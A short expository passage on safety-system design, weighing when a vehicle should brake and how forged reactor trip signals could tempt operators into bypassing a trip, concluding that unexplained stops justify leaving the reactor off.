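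The case for stopping is weaker for the vehicle. If an emergency stop in a busy junction causes a crash one time in 20, and driving on towards a real obstacle causes one half the time, the vehicle should brake only when the chance that the obstacle is real exceeds one in ten. Where stopping is as dangerous as carrying on, no amount of doubt justifies a stop. An attacker can choose the moment, so the designer has to use the value of h at the worst moment the attacker could pick, such as when the vehicle is in the middle of the junction.

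An attacker can exploit a flaw in the rule by forging stops. The reactor's trip faces a real demand about once a century. If somebody forges ten stops a year, only about one stop in a thousand is real, and the rule no longer favours stopping. With 20 forged stops a year, the restarts would burst the vessel once in 500 years, while random runaways would burst it once in 1,000 years without the trip. On these figures, a manager who proposed bypassing the trip would seem to be right.

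That arithmetic holds only if real demands stay at one a century after the trip is bypassed. An attacker who has forged 20 stops in a year may well be waiting for the bypass, and if they then cause a runaway with the alarm silenced as well, the vessel has at least a one in ten chance of bursting. So a run of unexplained stops is a reason to leave the reactor off until somebody finds the source. Leaving it off is expensive, but it also avoids the repeated restarts, which were the only danger in the false stops.

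Shutting down a railway or a power station for long causes harm elsewhere, so its designers have more reason to pay for identity checks and local stops, and to accept that these make a shutdown slightly less certain to work.
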